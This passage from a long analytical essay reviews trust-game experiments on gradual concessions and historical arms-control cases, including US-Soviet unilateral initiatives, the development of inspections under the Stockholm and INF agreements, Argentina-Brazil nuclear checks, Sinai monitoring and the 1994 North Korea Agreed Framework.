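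In the baseline version, the sender earned 24 a round by not trusting, 56 if the receiver returned high trust and 0 if the receiver betrayed it. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a relationship lasted four rounds on average. Never trusting was therefore worth 96. High trust was worth 224 with a trustworthy receiver and 72 with an untrustworthy one, because the sender would earn nothing in the first round and refuse to trust again. If p is the chance that the receiver is trustworthy, high trust pays when:

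- 224p + 72(1 − p) ≥ 96, which means p ≥ 24/152, or about 16 per cent

If the sender earns only 36 when the receiver returns trust, the threshold rises to a third. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and in the hardest version three more were computers that always betrayed it. The table shows the players' joint gains on a scale from 0, meaning no trust, to 1, meaning full cooperation in every round.

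| Version | Threshold for high trust | Gradual game | All-or-nothing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, and three computers that always betray | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. Small steps reduced joint gains when most senders would have taken the larger risk anyway, and raised them when senders had good reason to be afraid. Most arms rivals probably belong in the bottom row, where the gradual game still achieved only 13 per cent of the possible gains.

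The students also behaved like the patient cheats in Watson's model. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, human receivers returned low trust 59 per cent of the time but high trust only 24 per cent. Many said afterwards that they had imitated the trustworthy computer in the hope that the sender would offer more. Receivers also tended to return high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game, although they faced the same choice there. Kartal and her colleagues suggest that people who are tested often may infer that the sender expects betrayal, which weakens their wish to be honest. A rival that insists on very small steps might cause some of the distrust it is trying to overcome.

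### From students to governments

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change one thing at a time. Lindskold and Finch could change the wording of a note while keeping the partner's behaviour the same, which no historian can do with a president's speech. Their result is good evidence that an announcement can change how people interpret a concession, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be between governments.

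These results may not carry over to governments, partly because the stakes differ. The students in Kartal's experiment earned about €33 on average, and someone who trusted the wrong person could try again with another partner a few minutes later. A government that gave up the wrong weapon might not get another chance. None of these games let a player decide the contest for good with one betrayal, so they cannot show whether people would keep making concessions under that risk.

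Players also usually learned quickly and with certainty what the others had done, or at least what the group as a whole had done, so these experiments are a poor test of Osgood's rule that each step should be easy to check. A state may need months to find out whether its rival has closed a base, and may still be unsure. The games also involved only one kind of exchange, so they did not test his advice to make concessions in different fields.

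Finally, leaders have to persuade voters, investors or generals to accept a concession that the other side has not yet matched, while a student in an experiment answers to nobody. In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) treat the reactions of both the rival and a country's own public as things that can shape the course of a conflict. Government initiatives such as Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests include these pressures, but nobody can rerun them to see what another strategy would have achieved.

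## Did one-sided concessions slow the US-Soviet arms race?

The Soviet Union began matching Kennedy's test halt within days in 1963, and did the same after another American concession in 1991. But the United States declined to match the concessions Soviet leaders made in 1955 and from 1985 to 1987.

### 1955: an offer the United States did not want

After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors made a series of concessions much like those Osgood later recommended. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) recounts that the new leaders accepted the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, closed military bases in Finland and China, and cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. On 10 May 1955 they also proposed a disarmament treaty at United Nations talks, and that month the two sides were close to agreement on its main terms.

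The talks failed anyway. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the US government had not wanted an agreement. Evangelista calls the game "deadlock", meaning that at least one side prefers an arms race to joint restraint. Suppose a government values a race at 4 and joint restraint at 2, the reverse of the figures for the two AI companies. Racing alone is still worth 5 and holding back alone 0. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does. But it would also refuse a treaty that both sides were certain to keep. A concession by its rival raises its payoff from 4 to 5 and gives it no reason to respond.

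Soviet leaders could not easily tell an unwilling US government from a willing but suspicious one, because both might have refused them in much the same words. Eisenhower's officials dismissed the Soviet troop cuts as propaganda and said that economic conditions had forced them. Historians also had to wait for better evidence. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to declassify much of a memorandum on disarmament that the defence secretary had sent Eisenhower in June 1955, and Evangelista got the full text only in 1989.

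The suspicion had some basis. The cuts freed men for farms and factories, so even a hostile government might have made them. Khrushchev also weakened their effect by boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it. Still, Bowen (2021) judges in *Getting Your Message Across* that American officials misread the May 1955 offer. They may also have been determined to refuse it, in which case a more convincing offer would have made no difference. Evangelista thinks the episode counts against both leading theories. Tit-for-tat treats each state as a single player and so ignores the groups inside it that want more arms, while GRIT assumes that the obstacle is the leaders' image of the enemy.

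Khrushchev kept making military cuts for several years, although the United States did not match them. In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserve troops, and Khrushchev publicly abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before. Bunn and Holloway suggest that older Soviet leaders may have concluded that unilateral measures brought little beyond propaganda value, while some younger officials decided that a longer series, like the one Gorbachev later tried, might still destroy the West's image of the Soviet Union as an enemy.

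### 1963: a cheap concession to a willing rival

The two superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, each on condition that others did too. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections, and both countries resumed testing in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev resumed the talks, which stalled over inspections again.

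On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, as Russia Matters notes. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They signed it on 5 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Private talks then led to parallel limits on military budgets and on the production of material for warheads, and to the withdrawal of some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from East and West Germany.

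Kennedy gave up very little. The United States could continue testing underground, and it could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union did. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, even told the Senate that the treaty might increase America's nuclear lead, because the country was better at underground testing. In Kydd's model, the concession was a poor signal of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy government could also have made it without losing much.

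Khrushchev probably accepted it for reasons of his own. In Cameron's account, failure in Cuba had convinced him that confrontation could achieve nothing more, and he feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons. The treaty made such weapons much harder to develop for any signatory that did not already have them. It also came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to want them if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone. If Cameron is right, Kennedy hastened an agreement that both governments already had reason to want. That was still an achievement after five years of failed talks, but it did little to slow the arms race, because later administrations kept expanding and modernizing American nuclear forces.

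It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's tone resembled Osgood's, but he attached a condition to the test halt, which went against Osgood's rules. Bunn and Holloway call Kennedy's method conditional reciprocity, in which one side acts on condition that the other takes a specified step in return. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021), however, treats the episode as a case of GRIT, and notes that the catalogue of Kennedy's papers lists a copy of Osgood's book, sent by someone in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

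The exchange slowed within months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the "Kennedy experiment" and thought it had been almost too successful, according to a summary in Clinton St. Quarterly. The Soviet Union began to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or be seen to refuse. Meanwhile, West Germany objected bitterly and an American election was approaching. The remaining cooperation ended after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated.

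### 1985 to 1987: a test halt without a partner

Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, invited the United States to do the same and extended the halt repeatedly when it did not. He was following Osgood's advice more closely than Kennedy had, and he gave up more by doing so. When he extended the halt in August 1986, he pointed out that nuclear weapons cannot be upgraded without tests and that the United States was still testing.

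The Reagan administration treated the halt as propaganda. A US government analysis in FBIS Trends (1986) concluded that Gorbachev had aimed the August extension mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quoted the State Department giving a different reason for refusing, that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. A government that believes this will keep testing even if it is certain its rival has stopped. The game was again deadlock, at least over testing, and this time the US government had said publicly that it did not want a moratorium.

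Gorbachev's offer of inspections impressed the Reagan administration more than the Soviet halt in nuclear testing did. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve doubts about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because Soviet governments had refused such access for 25 years. The United States still did not stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in 1987.

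Meanwhile, in January 1986, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. When critics called this propaganda, he replied that they could test his intentions by accepting. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Reagan was privately interested and wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the treaty as all that the Soviet side could salvage from the abolition plan. Others credit the American arms build-up for the treaty, although Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that former Soviet leaders have denied that the build-up intimidated them. The test halt may have made Gorbachev more believable in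 the treaty talks, but the case for giving it much of the credit is weak.

Another Soviet test halt from the same years did get a response, this time from Congress. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev later continued its halt to testing them. The Reagan administration tested such a weapon in 1985. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept to its own halt, and it renewed the restriction in various forms until 1995. The leaders on both sides were the same as in the dispute over nuclear tests, but the outcome differed because enough members of Congress wanted this restraint and they controlled the money. Evangelista's criticism of theories that treat a state as a single player applies here too.

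### 1991: thousands of weapons in eight days

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for battlefield use. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts that in some respects went further, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Bush planned to dismantle more than 3,000 American warheads, and observers expected the Soviets to withdraw more than 10,000.

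The two governments moved this fast because they skipped most of the steps that make a treaty slow. Small teams prepared the measures, and the State Department did not take part until the last moment (Sokov and Potter, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*). As commander-in-chief, Bush could withdraw weapons without asking the Senate. Allies and the Soviet leadership learned of the plan only hours in advance, and Bush required a response only to his proposals for talks (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*). The two sides also did not negotiate over definitions or starting numbers, which had taken up most of the time in earlier talks on conventional forces in Europe. The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 but did not finish destroying the weapons until 2003.

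As in 1963, the United States gave up little. The Cold War was ending and it had less need of nuclear weapons overseas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed going further and eliminating all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some warheads in storage. Both governments also feared that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons. In the early 1990s an armed movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some, and the Soviet military had begun moving tactical weapons out of the outlying republics before Bush announced the American cuts. Some of the Soviet withdrawals would therefore probably have happened anyway, but the naval cuts are harder to explain this way.

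The lack of verification caused problems later. Both sides had promised to put certain weapons in "central storage". The Americans understood this to mean sites far from missile and naval bases, but the Russians meant any site under the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases.

Neither side had declared how many weapons it started with. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates of the 1991 Soviet arsenal that range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so a 75 per cent cut could have left Russia with anywhere from 3,000 to about 5,400 weapons. Six months after that statement, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives and called them a gesture of goodwill. In 2005 the US State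 Department complained that Russia had not said publicly whether it had eliminated several kinds of weapon. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely did complete its cuts, two or three years after saying it was not bound by the initiatives. In 2018 its foreign ministry said the initiatives were still fully relevant.

Gorbachev offered to negotiate a verifiable treaty on these weapons in 1991, but the United States was not ready to, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success because they produced deeper reductions than any treaty had. That judgement is fair, but the method proved hard to repeat. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed large cuts without a formal agreement, and Vladimir Putin agreed to match them but wanted a binding treaty. When Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration on further cuts in 2013, Russia refused to consider it without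 also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

### Does the other side reciprocate?

The evidence fits the claim that a one-sided concession can speed up or widen talks between governments that are ready for them. Bidgood goes a little too far in arguing that GRIT brought the rivals to the negotiating table under both Kennedy and the elder Bush, by cutting through each side's image of the other as an enemy. In the speech that announced the test halt, Kennedy also said that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records, so the Soviet side had already agreed to talk. Bush made his offer after years of improving relations. It led to new negotiations, which produced the START II treaty on long-range weapons, but the two sides had not been refusing to talk before then.

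The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, has published work arguing the opposite. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found almost no evidence that other countries match American nuclear restraint. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that hostile governments arm for their own political goals, with little regard for what the United States does, and that no adversary has reciprocated the United States' long halt to nuclear testing or its unilateral reductions.

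Much of this dispute is about what counts as restraint. From 1966 to 1979 the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles. The political scientists Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass treated this as a concession and found no sign of a Soviet response. Bunn and Holloway leave it out, because the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile and, as far as they know, was not seeking a response. They seem right, since a Soviet planner counting the warheads that could hit the Soviet Union would have seen a build-up.

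The choice of cases matters too. Trachtenberg and colleagues start in the late 1960s and ask whether others matched the United States. This leaves out 1963 and the times when the United States failed to respond. Four well-known episodes cannot show how often states reciprocate, but in these four the Soviet Union matched both American concessions and the American government matched neither Soviet one. The Soviet cuts of October 1991 also contradict any claim that nobody has ever matched American restraint. In the current halt to nuclear testing, the Soviet Union stopped before the United States. It carried out its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium in 1991, a year before Congress restricted American tests. China and France stopped in 1996.

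Dodge makes a stronger argument when she says that arms control tends to follow better relations rather than cause them. This fits 1991 well but 1963 less well, because Kennedy spoke only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, although Khrushchev had by then turned away from confrontation.

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) studied reciprocity between the great powers statistically. Bunn and Holloway report that this and similar quantitative work suggested GRIT had been much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act, with no request attached, seems to have been too little to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia. This fits the experiments on GRIT notes. But when Bunn and Holloway reviewed the history themselves, they found that conditional reciprocity had worked more often than either GRIT or tit-for-tat. Every reciprocated measure from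 1957 to 1972 was conditional, except that the two sides refrained from attacking each other's reconnaissance satellites.

### Concessions that put a leader at risk

A conditional offer protects the leader who makes it, because critics at home find it hard to complain of a giveaway when the rival has to give something too. That protection may make the offer less convincing. Bowen used archives to study nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, including troop cuts, arms control proposals and the Austrian treaty. He argues that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders visibly risked their own political position to send it, by going against the military or other powerful groups. A concession that places a heavy burden on the country may not persuade anyone if the leader can shift that burden onto the population.

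Bowen judges that American officials read five of the nine signals correctly and misread four. They were right about the most dramatic one, Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men in two years without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, more than NATO had sought in 14 years of talks. NATO gave up a planned short-range missile, and in November 1990 the two alliances completed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. But Soviet military leaders complained that the West had given too little, and many who shared that view supported the coup attempt against Gorbachev in August 1991. The West may have taken his concession seriously because it put him at real political risk.

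Attaching a condition to a concession makes it safer for the first mover at home but may do less to change the rival's mind. A rival may also believe a concession is real and still not reciprocate. Bowen finds that American officials correctly assessed Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut, yet the United States did not match it.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between the concessions that succeeded and those that failed is whether the other government, or some part of it with the power to act, already had reasons to want the result. Khrushchev wanted a test ban in 1963, Gorbachev wanted the tactical weapons under control in 1991, and Congress wanted to stop anti-satellite tests in 1986. Eisenhower's government did not want a disarmament treaty, and Reagan's did not want to stop nuclear testing. The cuts of 1988 are the most likely example of a concession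 changing what a rival wanted, but East-West relations had already improved a good deal by then.

How much leaders stood to lose from a concession helps explain why they dared to make it, more than whether it worked. Kennedy and Bush risked little, but the Soviet troop cuts of the 1950s also saved money, and Gorbachev could end his test halt whenever he liked. Private contact seems to have helped. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before all the successful conditional measures that followed the Cuban crisis, whereas from 1945 to 1961 the United States kept rejecting Soviet attempts to set up regular secret channels. It also helped if the other side could respond with a simple order, as when Khrushchev stopped tests and Gorbachev recalled warheads without first settling the details of a treaty.

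Verification mattered most when cheating could bring a serious advantage. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to ban atmospheric tests because each side could detect them from outside the other's territory, but they could not agree on underground tests, which seemed at the time to require on-site inspections. In 1991 Bush could do without inspections because his military no longer needed the weapons he was giving up, whatever the Soviet Union did with its own. A government asked to give up weapons it still relied on would want to check what its rival was doing.

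## How did military rivals come to accept inspections?

The disagreement over inspections that kept a ban on underground tests out of the 1963 treaty lasted for decades. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) reports that the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union since the 1950s, but few agreements included them until the late 1980s. Soviet governments regarded inspection as licensed spying. Their concern had some basis, because an inspector who checks a shed for forbidden missiles also sees whatever else is there.

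Secrecy also makes a refusal to admit inspectors hard to interpret. Suppose eight of ten governments keep an agreement and two cheat. Both cheats refuse inspection, but so do four of the honest governments, because a visit would expose unrelated secrets. A government that refuses is then twice as likely to be honest as to be cheating. If new rules protect those secrets and only one honest government still refuses, two of the three refusals come from cheats. Limiting what inspectors may see can therefore make it easier to tell who is cheating.

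In the early 1950s, an American advisory committee chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended verification that could detect major violations without demanding more openness than the Soviet Union could tolerate, according to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*. The two sides took more than thirty years to agree on such a level of openness, and they began with inspections of military exercises, which are hard to hide anyway.

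### From observers to inspectors

The table shows how much access grew across three agreements. The first two covered military exercises in Europe and each had 35 members. The third, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, was between the United States and the Soviet Union alone.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states disclosed | Exercises of over 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | Exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Numbers and locations of all missiles covered |
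| Who could look | Observers, if the host chose to invite them | Observers at larger exercises, and inspectors whom the host could not refuse | Inspectors at listed sites, some of them resident |
| Limit on inspections | No right to inspect | Three a year in any one country | More than 340 in the first year |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Listed sites across the country |

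At the Stockholm talks, which opened in 1984, NATO wanted inspections, while the Soviet bloc preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* recounts that by June 1986 Britain and West Germany had drafted a compromise that gave up on-site inspection in return for better treatment of observers. This proved unnecessary, because on 26 June Gorbachev took the very unusual step of inviting his Stockholm negotiator to a Politburo meeting, and backed him over the objections of Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. In August Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. His announcement showed Western governments, which could not see the argument in the Politburo, that the head of the Soviet military was now committed to the result.

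Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits Gorbachev, his foreign minister and the negotiator, who together overcame resistance from the army and the KGB. Hotta does not think the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April was decisive. Whether or not it was, a political decision came before the inspections.

The rules let inspectors see armies well, but not much else. A team of four could enter within 36 hours of a request and stay for 48 hours, observing from the ground or the air with its own cameras and binoculars. The host could keep the team out of military installations, ships and vehicles. But it could not close off areas where large exercises might take place, according to the U.S. Department of State's text of the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. This compromise was workable because a host could not hide 13,000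 soldiers in a restricted building.

The 35 members carried out only five inspections in 1987, including one by the United States. Lundin argues that so few inspections could not have been meant mainly to prevent a surprise attack, and that they were valuable because they established the principle of inspection, which military officials in the Soviet Union and several other countries had resisted.

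### Seismometers near the test site

In May 1986, while diplomats were still arguing in Stockholm, a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. By July American scientists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The American government had never had such access. Seismometers record ground vibrations, so they can detect an underground explosion and help estimate its size without revealing how the bomb works.

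At first the stations had no Soviet tests to record, because Gorbachev's moratorium was in force. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the scientists switch off their instruments during tests. The stations were therefore little use for monitoring the Soviet military, but they showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which outsiders needed to know to judge Soviet tests from a distance. They also carried little risk for Gorbachev, since he could have sent a few scientists home without breaking a treaty. He had already decided to seek a test ban, and the stations let him show that foreign instruments could operate on Soviet soil.

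### Counting missiles without looking inside them

Gorbachev made the INF Treaty possible in February 1987 by dropping his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also settle the disputes over long-range weapons and missile defence. In March the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting and were willing to go further, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

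The American government then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. That September, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, said the prospect of letting them into American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. The United States softened its position, and Time quoted a Soviet spokesman praising the change. A government can easily demand complete access when its rival is sure to refuse, and the Americans realized how much they wanted to hide only after the Soviet Union agreed.

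The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. The CIA's deputy director admitted in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that this could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere. American officers were less worried, because a secret missile force would need bases, training and test flights, which satellites would probably detect.

The checking proceeded in stages:

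- Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. American officers said the Soviet figures were fuller than what their own intelligence had gathered.
- In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the sites to check the declarations. The treaty listed 130 Soviet sites for these visits and 31 American ones.
- Inspectors watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles, and then confirmed that it had closed the bases.
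- Each side could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.
- Up to 30 inspectors lived beside one factory in each country, in Utah and in the Soviet town of Votkinsk, and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Votkinsk had been closed to foreigners, as Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, notes.

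Inspectors' access grew from one agreement to the next, but within the INF Treaty it was greatest at the beginning and then shrank. This made sense because inspectors had the most to find out then, when neither side had confirmed the other's figures and thousands of missiles still existed.

The short-notice visits limited a cheat's time to hide anything. Inspectors had to give 16 hours' notice, but they did not have to name the site until at least four hours after they landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site.

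Other rules protected secrets. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that inspectors could measure a missile from the outside but not open it, and could look into a covered space only if it was large enough to hold a banned item. Only the hosts could operate the cameras, and each side received a copy of every photograph. The inspectors reported facts and left their governments to decide whether the other side had complied. Before hosting a visit, each side also stopped normal work at the base and covered serial numbers and maintenance instructions.

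Inspectors never saw the most sensitive components, because each side removed the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying a missile. The treaty did not require either side to count or dismantle the warheads. This kept bomb designs secret, but it also meant that the two governments had agreed to destroy 2,692 missiles and none of their warheads. In 1990 the US Navy was still resisting inspections of the warheads it carried on ships.

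The officers involved thought the inspections created trust. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, had been a military attaché in Moscow and had spent days trying to photograph an SS-20 missile from a distance. In 1988 he sheltered from the rain inside an SS-20 canister with a Soviet colonel. The general in charge of the Soviet test range called the trust between the two sides' officers "an unexpected but very welcome result", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’*. These officers were speaking to reporters when both governments wanted the treaty to look successful. Lajoie's remark that, after three months of inspections, verifying cuts in long-range missiles seemed "less awesome" is better evidence, because it concerns what the inspectors had learned to do. A political decision led to the inspections, which then made the next agreement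 easier to imagine.

The right to inspect ended in 2001, after 13 years, and Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty forbade. Continuing the inspections might not have prevented this, since they covered only sites listed in the 1980s.

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compared 43 arms control negotiations and agreements and found that agreements lasted longer when they had a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as those of Stockholm. This is encouraging, but governments with better relations may be more willing to accept such measures, and their agreements might have lasted without them.

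### Measuring each other's explosions

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1976 treaty set the same limit for peaceful nuclear explosions, but the United States did not ratify either until 1990. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the hard rock around Semipalatinsk carried vibrations better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same size.

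The administration wanted to measure explosions by lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. As it spreads, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. But this method requires foreign technicians to work beside the bomb before it goes off, and the cable can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design. Negotiators had to agree on equipment to block those signals. Seismometers were less intrusive, and the Soviet side preferred them.

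In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side tried out the methods on the other's territory. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and both treaties came into force that December.

Of all the superpower schemes, this one is the closest to a case where inspection removed an obstacle to an agreement. The leaders had signed the treaties long before, and an experiment could help settle the dispute because it was partly about physics. But critics suspected that the Reagan administration demanded so much verification partly to delay a complete test ban. Gallagher argues that what counts as enough verification always depends on political beliefs, such as how useful people think nuclear weapons are. Better measurements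 would not have satisfied an administration that did not want the treaties.

### Argentina and Brazil: presidents first, inspectors later

Argentina and Brazil settled their worst quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were still under military rule. Neither had nuclear weapons, but in the early 1980s both were secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb.

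Argentina and Brazil's civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, agreed in 1985 to work together on nuclear policy. In 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Sarney invited him to the Brazilian navy's plant at Aramar. A president on a tour cannot tell how much uranium a plant has enriched, so the visits verified almost nothing. But each president showed his rival a plant that his own armed forces or nuclear officials had kept secret, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were planning to build a bomb in secret.

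Brazil and Argentina introduced proper checks afterwards. In 1990 they agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run it. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. In December 1991 they also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

An inspector from a rival nuclear programme knows what to look for, which is useful for catching cheats and also for stealing designs. Brazil puts panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to hide them from inspectors, and in 2004 this led to a dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two sides reached a compromise because inspectors mainly need to know how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and how enriched it is, and they can measure all of that without seeing the centrifuges.

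Here too, the political decision came before the inspections. Still, the two countries are a good example of building trust step by step. Over six years, they moved from talks to visits to shared accounts to permanent inspectors, each step exposing a little more than the last.

### Egypt and Israel: letting a third party look

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two countries fought over it again in 1973. Israel then returned the peninsula in pieces. In 1974 it withdrew from the Suez Canal, and United Nations troops occupied a buffer zone between the armies. In 1975 it agreed to return some oil fields and to withdraw from two mountain passes that an army would have to use to cross the desert. Each piece was valuable to Egypt by itself, and Israel kept the rest as security.

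Neither Egypt nor Israel would leave the passes to the other, so the United States offered to watch them. From February 1976, American civilians monitored the approaches with ground sensors and reported any unauthorized movement to both governments. Egypt and Israel each kept a surveillance station nearby, which the Americans also supervised. The United States also photographed the area from aircraft and gave both sides the results.

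A third party eased the problem of secrecy because neither army had to let the other's officers inspect its positions. Both still had to show their positions to the United States and trust it to report honestly. They had good reason to accept this, since each wanted American aid and could lose American support by cheating.

The monitors made the 1975 withdrawal less dangerous, but the peace that followed began with a political decision by Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who flew to Jerusalem in November 1977. By then the monitors had been working for 21 months, so Israeli leaders had some evidence that Egypt would respect a limited agreement. Under the 1979 peace treaty, Israel left the rest of Sinai in stages by April 1982, when a multinational force that included American troops took over the monitoring.

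Lippert (2025) argues in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that buffer zones appeal to enemies when neither expects a decisive victory. This seems to fit Sinai, where another war would have badly damaged both countries. Both governments already had reason to stop fighting, and the monitors reduced the risk of a surprise attack.

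## Why did staged nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran collapse?

Israel returned Sinai in stages, and Egypt kept the peace after the last part was returned. The United States tried a similar method with North Korea from 1994 and with Iran from 2013. North Korea and Iran would each give up parts of their nuclear programmes in stages, in return for fuel, money or relief from sanctions. Some of these deals held for years before they collapsed. North Korea has since built dozens of nuclear weapons, and the United States and Israel have twice gone to war with Iran.

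### North Korea's freeze

Running a nuclear reactor produces plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for use in bombs. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium at its Yongbyon site than it admitted. An 18-month crisis followed, and it ended when North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The two governments agreed on this order of steps:

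- North Korea would immediately freeze its working reactor, two larger ones under construction and its extraction plant, and inspectors would monitor the freeze.
- The United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first of two new reactors was ready.
- An international consortium would build the new reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003.
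- When much of the building work was complete, but before the main nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let inspectors find out how much plutonium it had made in the past.
- North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors when the second new one was complete.

The deal therefore left the question that had started the crisis until near the end, and the construction that had to come first fell far behind schedule. In November 2002, the US Congressional Research Service (2002) called progress "very slow" and reported that the new reactors were unlikely to be ready until well after 2010.

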